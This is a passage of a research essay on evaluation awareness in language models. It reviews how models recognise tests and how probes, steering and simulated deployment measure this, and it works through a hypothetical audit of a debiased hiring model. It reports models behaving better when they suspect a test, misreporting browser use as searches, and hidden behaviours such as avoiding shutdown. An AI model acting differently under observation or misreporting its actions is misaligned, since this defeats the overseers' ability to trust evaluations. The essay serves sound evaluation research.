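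In this example, adding more prompts of the same kind helps slowly, because the model fails to recognise one in a hundred as a test. If the model recognises every test, more prompts don't help at all, because both explanations predict the same results and the likelihood ratio stays at 1. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), tougher red-teaming has the same weakness if the prompts still contain cues that mark them as tests.

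Training can make a model both better behaved and more likely to recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through its training. On prompts from an honesty benchmark, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the pretrained model to 6.1% after the last stage. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *EvalDetectBench* cites a rise from 20% to 80% over training, a figure from the developer's system card. Neither increase shows that recognition caused the good conduct, since the same training could have taught both separately.

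Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025). For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Anthropic explains in the system card, quoted by Willison, that the model often said it was in a test and probably recognised the scenarios even when it said nothing.

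### Three measures that disagree

Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, ask it whether a conversation is a test, or train a probe on its activations to distinguish test conversations from others.

The UK AI Security Institute used the first two methods in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which models worked as research assistants in an imagined AI lab. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than half as often. But when the Institute asked the models to distinguish its sabotage tests and simulated coding sessions from real use, Opus 4.5 was as accurate as Sonnet 4.5 or slightly more so. Counting mentions alone would have made the newer model look worse at recognising tests.

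Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the Institute could not read its reasoning. The count can also exaggerate the problem, because it included passing remarks, and models often went on to reason as if the situation were real.

Asking models directly whether a transcript is a test gives higher figures. In *EvalDetectBench*, twelve models read 746 transcripts of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, they would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

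The answers also depend on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts from two work-related benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation for a task, but over 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin.

The model that wrote the transcript also biases the ratings. Every model that judged the real conversations rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, mostly because of style. Having another model rewrite up to nine of the final messages did not remove the bias. An alignment intervention that changes how a model writes could therefore make its transcripts seem more or less like tests without changing its ability to recognise tests.

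Probes can be used without asking the model whether it recognises a test, but they may detect the format of a benchmark instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on a Llama model in the usual way, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of real use. She then rewrote real messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but it didn't classify any of a set of conversational test items as tests.

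A probe she trained on tests and real messages in both formats misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational tests. This is better evidence of a real signal, but all the conversational tests came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned that dataset's style.

Heidari and colleagues compared probes for evaluation awareness with unprompted mentions of being tested in six open-weight models. At the best layer, a probe on each model's activations ranked a test above a real conversation more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The probe's score for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted mentions better.

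The widest comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), applied six measures to up to 37 open-weight models. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant: models that were better at identifying tests were less affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed (ρ = −0.79, p < 0.001). This correlation would survive a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons, and it persisted after the researchers controlled for model size. How well a model identified tests was unrelated to how well a probe could distinguish tests from non-tests using the model's activations.

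In one Gemma model, rewording the prompts reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. A low result on one measure therefore does not rule out evaluation awareness.

### Making tests resemble real use

The most direct remedy is to remove the cues. The UK AI Security Institute built a test environment that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Most models did worse than chance at telling the results of ordinary coding tasks run there from the Institute's real use of Claude Code, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still identify the sabotage scenarios, and they often cited the unusually high stakes in their reasoning.

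If a task looks like a test, a realistic environment won't hide that. The Institute argues that this matters less if the task would also look like a test in real use, because the model would then be equally suspicious in both settings.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on real conversations instead of invented tasks. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model counts misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how the new model will behave after release. Once the model is released, the same grader counts misbehaviour in its real conversations to check the forecast.

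They compared evaluation awareness in real use with that in traditional tests, using GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoned about how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The match may be somewhat closer than it would be for a new model, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations. A new model could recognise the test from the change of style.

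The forecasts had mixed success. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, simulated deployment predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of cases. Where the researchers could compare it with a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them, simulated deployment was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

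For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model was a strong baseline. Simulated deployment beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, beating the baseline in 8 of them.

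The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

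Because the same grader produced the forecasts and the real rates, any misbehaviour it cannot detect is missing from both, and the forecasts will still look accurate.

Simulated deployment suits alignment interventions because researchers can run the same conversations through the model before and after the change. If misbehaviour falls as much in these conversations as it did on the benchmark, test recognition is a poor explanation for the improvement. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Ordinary chats also rarely give a model the chance to blackmail someone, so simulated deployment can't check a perfect score on Anthropic's honeypots.

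### Reducing the internal signal of a test

When a test involves a rare and extreme situation, researchers can change the model's activations instead of the test. If a direction in those activations represents being tested, steering away from it should make the model act more as it would in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports experiments of this kind on honeypots and on longer automated audits. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that internal features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read the blackmail scenario. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

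If misconduct rises when researchers suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, this suggests that recognition had contributed to the good behaviour, provided that an equally large random change raises misconduct less. Suppose misconduct rises from 1% to 9% when they suppress the signal, but only to 2% when they make the random change. Most of the rise is then specific to the signal. If the random change also raised misconduct to 9%, the researchers might only have damaged the model's safety training.

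Comparing against random directions can't rule out that the chosen direction also represents something else. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four steering strategies from Claude system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Only one strategy, a contrast between fiction and reality, transferred, and it mixed evaluation awareness with harmfulness. Suppressing such a direction might increase misconduct because the model becomes worse at recognising harm, even if its belief about being tested played no part. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the steered model still correctly identifies harmful requests.

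The same study used a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known problem so that researchers can check whether their methods find it. This one was trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. The researchers separated a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing how to act. When they steered the model along a recognition direction, it acted more as it did in tests, but its mentions of tests did not increase proportionally. Recognition can therefore affect behaviour without appearing in the model's written reasoning, at least in a model trained to have this problem.

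Recognising a test can also make a model less safe. Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three layers. Steering it towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer harmful requests, and steering it towards "evaluation" with more, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect. One possible reason is that the model treats tests as hypothetical. In a separate experiment, describing the situation as hypothetical raised a Qwen model's harmful compliance by 30 points. Across 35 models, however, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it mentioned a grader. Researchers should therefore measure the direction of the effect in each model.

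If misconduct does not rise after steering, the reason may only be that the model still recognises most of the tests. For the earlier model, which misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, reducing recognition from 99% of tests to 95% raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. In 200 runs, the researcher should expect one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Removing recognition completely would lead to about 20 failures.

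Steering may only partly remove a model's ability to recognise tests. When Nayan and colleagues steered three models at a single layer, the models' ability to identify tests barely changed. Counting how often a model mentions tests may also fail to show whether the signal is gone. Heidari and colleagues could increase mentions by steering, but steering the other way did not consistently reduce mentions, which were already close to zero. A negative result is more convincing if the steered model can no longer identify tests when asked and a newly trained probe also fails to identify them.

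Training can also reduce the signal in a model's activations that indicates a test-like situation. Santos-Grueiro trained models to make this signal hard for a classifier to detect in selected activations. This reduced three kinds of deliberately built misbehaviour without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, the misbehaviour fell even where the classifier could still detect the signal, so the improvement does not show that these models had lost the ability to recognise a test-like situation.

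Anthropic's later system cards report more awareness of being tested but are less clear about its effects. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Claude Opus 4.8 also mentioned them more often than its recent predecessors, but one automated audit found the opposite. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of the model's system card, Anthropic seemed confident that the audit was wrong.

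The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading activations examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations seemed to connect awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

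These figures don't mean that 43% of the model's good behaviour was a response to being tested, because the model might have made the same choices without the awareness. The CHIVE experiments also showed how poorly such tools identify the causes of behaviour. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness improved or worsened the model's conduct, or by how much. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to run the same audits with the signal suppressed and with random changes of equal size, and publish the rates of misconduct for each.

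## How can one study combine these kinds of evidence?

Suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested can rule out one explanation for a flat score, but at least five others remain, and no single method separates them all. Raj and colleagues could not tell whether their debiasing had changed how models process social cues. They suggest combining human evaluation with tests of behaviour and analyses of internal representations. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how such a study could work.

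An employer uses a language model to decide which job applicants to interview. The model scores 99% on a bias benchmark both before and after training meant to stop it from considering gender. An audit found that the original model selected women for interviews more often than men with the same résumé, by 4 percentage points in plain prompts and 10 points when the prompt described the company. The employer wants to know whether the trained model decides on qualifications alone.

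### What each explanation predicts

The "gap" in the table is the difference in interview rates between résumés with women's names and otherwise identical résumés with men's names. The counterfactual pairs use plain prompts, and the stress test adds details about the company. The internal manipulation switches off whatever the training added to the network. The last column repeats the counterfactual pairs while suppressing the model's signal that it is being tested.

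| Explanation | Margin on benchmark | Stress test | Counterfactual pair | New probe for gender | Internal manipulation | Test-recognition check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Unchanged | 10-point gap | 4-point gap | Accurate | Gap unchanged | 4-point gap |
| Old mechanism stronger | Probably lower | Gap above 10 | Gap above 4 | Accurate | Gap shrinks | Gap above 4 |
| Local fix | Higher | Gap remains | No gap | Accurate | Gap may return | No gap |
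| Suppression | Higher | No gap | No gap | Accurate | Gap returns | No gap |
| Test recognition | Higher | No gap if it looks like a test | No gap | Accurate | Gap may return | Gap returns |
| Replacement | Higher | No gap | No gap | Accurate or not | No gap | No gap |

Four columns are enough to separate all fifteen pairs of explanations:

- Counterfactual pairs still show a gap if the training had no effect or strengthened the old mechanism, and the size of the gap distinguishes these two. Under the other four explanations there is no gap.
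- The stress test separates a local fix from suppression and from replacement.
- The test-recognition check separates test recognition from a local fix, suppression and replacement.
- Only the internal manipulation separates suppression from replacement.

The margin is still worth measuring because it takes almost no effort and gives an early sign of whether the training did anything. A model may represent gender without using it, so the probe is a poor way to choose between explanations, but it can show where in the network to look for a remaining gender signal.

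Each row describes a pure case, but a result can fit more than one row. For example, if the training added an offset that works only in plain prompts, the result is both suppression and a local fix, and the stress test will still show a gap.

### Deciding in advance what would refute the hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to specify what evidence would falsify a proposed mechanism. The employer's hypothesis is replacement, meaning that decisions depend on qualifications and no longer on gender. Before testing, the employer could agree to abandon it if any of these things happened:

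- The gap exceeded 1 point in either direction, even in realistic prompts.
- Switching off something the training added brought the gap back.
- The model relearned to use gender much faster than a model that had never used it.

The limit on the gap applies in both directions because models differ in which groups they favour in hiring. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black candidates over White ones. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found that Gemma and LLaMA models favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. In one of its hiring tests, two instructions not to discriminate more than doubled the bias.

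The researcher should also fix the analysis in advance. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) divides the test items into one set for developing the method, one for choosing details such as the layer to manipulate, and one for a final test that the researcher runs only once.

### Treated runs and control runs

The employer then trains five treated models and five controls. The treated models learn from pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name and have the same decision. The controls learn from the same number of decisions in the same format, but each résumé appears under only one name and the decisions come from the original model.

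Comparing treated models only with the original can misstate the size of an effect. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write in a shorter, plainer style and tested it on ambiguous questions about social groups, where the correct answer is "unknown". On average, three models with this training answered wrongly 0.82 percentage points more often than the original. Three controls, trained on the same prompts with unedited answers, did so 1.53 points less often than the original. The effect of the edited answers is therefore about 2.3 points, almost three times the difference between the treated models and the original. The two groups' results did not overlap, but with only three runs in each group, a permutation test gives p = 0.10.

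A control can also isolate the effect of one part of the training. *Self-Debias* (2026) compares a model trained to correct its own biased reasoning with a control trained on the same data without the self-correction examples. The two models diverged sharply once the researchers asked them to correct themselves, so the improvement did not come only from learning to give neutral answers.

Repeating a run with different random seeds also reduces the risk of being misled by one unlucky result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs differed only in their random seed, and one scored more than 7 points below the other two.

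### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Suppose that, with five runs in each group, the benchmark margin rises by about 1.5 nats in the treated models and 0.3 in the controls, and every treated model improves more than every control. This gives p = 0.008, so the content of the training had some effect even though the benchmark score did not move.

The employer next runs the counterfactual pairs and the stress test. It gives each model 500 résumés, each under both a woman's name and a man's name, and reads the probability of an interview directly from the model's output. If the difference between the two names has a standard deviation of 8 points across résumés, the 90% interval for the average gap is about ±0.6 points (1.645 × 8/√500). A typical treated model has a gap of 0.2 points in realistic prompts, so the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8 points, within the 1-point tolerance. The controls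 still show a gap of about 9 points.

Finally, the gap stays closed when the employer suppresses the signal of a test, which leaves only suppression and replacement.

### Lost abilities and unreliable graders

A model that interviewed everybody would also show no gap, so the employer should compare acceptance rates before and after training, and check that removing relevant experience from a résumé still lowers the applicant's chance of an interview.

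An intervention can also cause a subtler loss by weakening a useful behaviour that shares components with the unwanted one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that giving in to a user's unsupported objections shares components with changing an answer in response to good evidence, which helps explain why reducing the first often reduced the second. Similarly, a screening model trained to ignore gender might give too little weight to experience at a women's health clinic.

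Bias scores can also improve because a model answers fewer questions. On ambiguous questions, the rate of stereotyped answers is

share of questions answered × share of those answers that fit the stereotype

If a model answers 20% of the questions and 60% of its answers fit the stereotype, it gives stereotyped answers to 12% of all questions. If it answers only 10%, that rate falls to 6%, even though 60% of its answers still fit the stereotype. In Han's experiments, most of the change in stereotyped answers came from changes in how often the models answered. Han warns against concluding that the models' underlying preferences stayed the same, because each model answered a different set of questions.

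If the screening model writes assessments instead of answering yes or no, the employer also has to check the grader. Han used two automated detectors to find required warnings in financial advice. Agreement between them ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 depending on which version of the model had written the text, so a grader that works on the original model's text may fail on the trained model's. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. As a precaution, people can grade a sample from every group of models without knowing which model wrote each assessment.

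### Searching for suppression

The employer now looks for an offset that cancels a remaining preference for women. The employer can start with the components whose outputs differ most between treated and control models on the development résumés, replacing each component's output with its average and measuring the gap again. These experiments need their own controls, and a random change of the same size may not be enough.

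Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was included. He then tested whether the models used this cue again when explaining their answers. In one model, manipulating a direction that represented the cue had a clear effect, which was larger than that of comparable random directions with all three seeds. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it had little to do with the content of the cue.

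The equivalent control for the screening model is to scramble the gender labels and repeat the whole search. The employer should also measure how much each manipulation changed the activations, because directions of equal length can still produce changes of different sizes. It should also check that the altered model still works. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that setting the race and gender directions to zero left some Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, which is one reason they used a neutral midpoint instead.

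Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, failing to find an offset means only that suppression is "not established", since the search may have missed one. To measure how strongly this result favours replacement, the employer needs to run the search on models whose mechanism is known. It can create suppression models by adding an offset to the original model, and approximate replacement models by training from the start on résumés without signs of gender. If the search finds nothing in 90% of the replacement models and 30% of the suppression models, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, in favour of replacement.

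Relearning can provide a second test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) studied five models with hidden behaviours, such as laziness or avoiding shutdown, that appeared only in narrow situations. When a small share of each model's weights was fine-tuned on 450 blatant examples of its behaviour, the behaviour generalised faster than in a control model in all five cases. The best share of weights to train varied, so the employer should choose it using the models with known mechanisms. If relearning is slow in 80% of the replacement models and 20% of the suppression models, slow relearning has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of replacement.

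### Adding up the evidence

If the employer starts with even odds and the two results are independent, the odds multiply:

1 × 3 × 4 = 12 to 1 in favour of replacement, or 92%

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain in *Every pooling rule has its world* that this is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent given either hypothesis. Among models that suppress the gender preference, for example, those that pass the search must be no more likely than the rest to pass the relearning test. This assumption often fails when several measurements rely on the same dataset or model, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out.

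Two tests that use the same kind of prompts can miss the same bias. If both use résumés from IT workers, for example, neither will detect a remaining preference for women that appears only in applications for nursing jobs. If a model that passes the search while only suppressing the preference has a 50% chance of also passing the relearning test, instead of 20%, the second likelihood ratio falls from 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

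| Relation between the two results | Odds for replacement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Partly dependent, as above | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| Every model that passes the relearning test also passes the search | 4 to 1 | 80% |

In the last row, the search adds nothing to what the relearning test already established.

Shared training runs matter when the claim is about the training method instead of one model. Suppose a good method leads to replacement in 80% of runs and a bad one in 20%. Even if the employer knew for certain that one model's mechanism had been replaced, this would favour the good method by only 4 to 1. With a combined likelihood ratio of 12 for that model, the ratio for the method is

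(0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 3.1

More tests of the same model cannot raise this figure above 4. But the same results on three independently trained models would give about 3.1³, or 29 to 1, if the three sets of tests were also independent.

Safety engineers have studied similar problems for decades. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed an argument that combined testing with a formal check of the software. In one plausible example, adding the formal check reduced the doubt left after testing by two-thirds. Under other assumptions, a second piece of entirely favourable evidence lowered confidence. For the employer, this could happen if another perfect result made it seem more likely that a faulty grader was passing everything.

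The exact odds are only as reliable as the estimated probabilities used to calculate them, and few employers will have enough models with known mechanisms to estimate those probabilities well. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption matters most. Here, testing more models and more kinds of job would help more than repeating the search on the same résumés.

### When behaviour and internal evidence conflict

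Suppose instead that the treated model shows no gap in any behavioural test, but switching off one component opens a gap of 6 points. Switching off a random component opens a gap of only 0.5 points.

The employer should first run the scrambled-label control. If it opens a gap of 4 points, most of the effect comes from disturbing the network in general, and the conflict largely disappears. If it opens a gap of 0.5 points, both results are probably right, and the model treats men and women equally because a preference and an offset cancel each other. The employer can then no longer claim replacement, but can still say that the gap is below 1 point on the kinds of application tested. Repeating the tests after every update would also be sensible, since further training could disturb the offset.

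If instead there is a gap in real applications but no sign inside the model that gender matters, the behavioural evidence should count for more. A gap that appears repeatedly is real whatever its cause, whereas researchers may have looked in the wrong place inside the model.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a case where evidence from behaviour and weights conflicted. Researchers edited models' weights to change their behaviour and then fine-tuned the models. In one setting, an edit had removed refusals, and fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost behaviour. It did so by some means other than reversing the edit, since a measure of reversal in the weights was only 0.010. Fine-tuning changed the edited direction 2.9 times as much as random directions, but mostly in ways that did not undo the edit.

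Across 20 runs, the correlation between recovered behaviour and reversal of the edit was only 0.23 (p = 0.32). With so few runs, the 95% interval extends from about −0.24 to 0.61, so the two could still be considerably related.

### What outsiders can learn without the weights

Many employers can use a model only through its developer's service. They can still run counterfactual pairs and stress tests. Some services also return output probabilities, which employers can use to estimate margins.

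*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) shows how to make such tests more reliable. The researchers asked the model to identify each applicant's race and gender, to check that it had picked up the signals in the edited applications. They also reworded the prompt in four ways by having a model translate it into another language and back. The effects of race and gender were consistent across these prompts but varied modestly in size. When calculating uncertainty, the researchers grouped all the edited versions of the same real application.

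Removing a feature can also show how much it matters. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in a Japanese company, found that removing candidates' names eliminated almost all of the models' preference for women. An employer can remove names regardless of the model's mechanism, although other details may still reveal a candidate's gender.

An outsider who sees only a model's outputs can't distinguish every explanation. Realistic prompts differ from the training examples and also look less like tests, so a gap that appears only in such prompts could mean either that the fix is local or that the model recognizes tests. Suppression and replacement are even harder to tell apart, unless the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, which makes a relearning test possible. Without control runs, an outsider also can't tell whether the fairness examples or some other part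 of the training closed the gap. An outsider can usually establish only that gender no longer changes decisions much on applications like those tested.

### How much evidence is enough?

How strong the evidence must be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur derives a rule by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the release would be 100 times as harmful, the odds that the model is safe should be at least 100 to 1. For the screening model, odds of 4.8 to 1 justify relying on replacement only if a mistake would be less than about five times as harmful as further testing.

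| Evidence | What the employer can claim | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Margins rise more in treated runs than in controls | The training content had some effect | Further tests and monitoring |
| One model shows no gap in paired and realistic tests | This model treats applications like those tested equally | Monitored use on similar applications |
| Several treated runs show no gap, and the controls do | The training content closed the gap | Using the same training for similar models |
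| Validated searches and relearning tests also find no suppression | Decisions probably no longer depend on gender | Part of a safety case that covers new jobs and later updates |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis provides 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. They then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two are diverse enough, which gives 89.5%.

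That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which seems too pessimistic if the only worry is that the evidence overlaps. Even if the analysis added nothing, the test results would still support the claim at 95%. Averaging 99.5% and 95% with weights of 90% and 10% gives about 99%. The lower figure makes more sense if the remaining 10% covers flaws that would undermine both the tests and the analysis, such as an unreliable grader.

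### Does the mechanism matter if the decisions are fair?

Somebody could object that only behaviour matters. A rejected applicant has reason to care whether gender affected the decision, but not whether the model ignored gender or cancelled out its effect.

In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) answer a similar objection by arguing that how a system reaches a result is often the best guide to what it will do in new conditions. They cite research on controllers for walking robots. Some controllers had learned to respond to sensors, while a much simpler one ignored them and moved the legs in a fixed rhythm. All performed comparably on the usual benchmarks, but when the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers did much worse and the simple one kept working. Anyone who knew which controllers used the sensors could have predicted this.

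The reply doesn't show that researchers always need to look inside a model. Cherep, Singh and Maes mainly recommend better behavioural tests, and a test with noisy sensors would have exposed the difference between the controllers. An employer who never updates the screening model and uses it only for IT jobs may learn everything they need from such tests. An employer who updates it every month could repeat the tests each time, which may be cheaper than an internal study.

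Internal evidence is more valuable when behavioural tests can't cover the important situations in time, for example when a developer releases a model that thousands of employers will fine-tune. Even then, it has to improve predictions, which the tools for reading activations failed to do in the CHIVE experiments. The employer can check whether it does at the next update. If the intervention suppressed the old mechanism, further training may reopen the gap, but if it replaced the mechanism, the gap should stay closed unless the new data teaches the model to use gender again. If predictions based on the internal evidence are no better than assuming that nothing will change, the employer has little reason to pay for another internal study.
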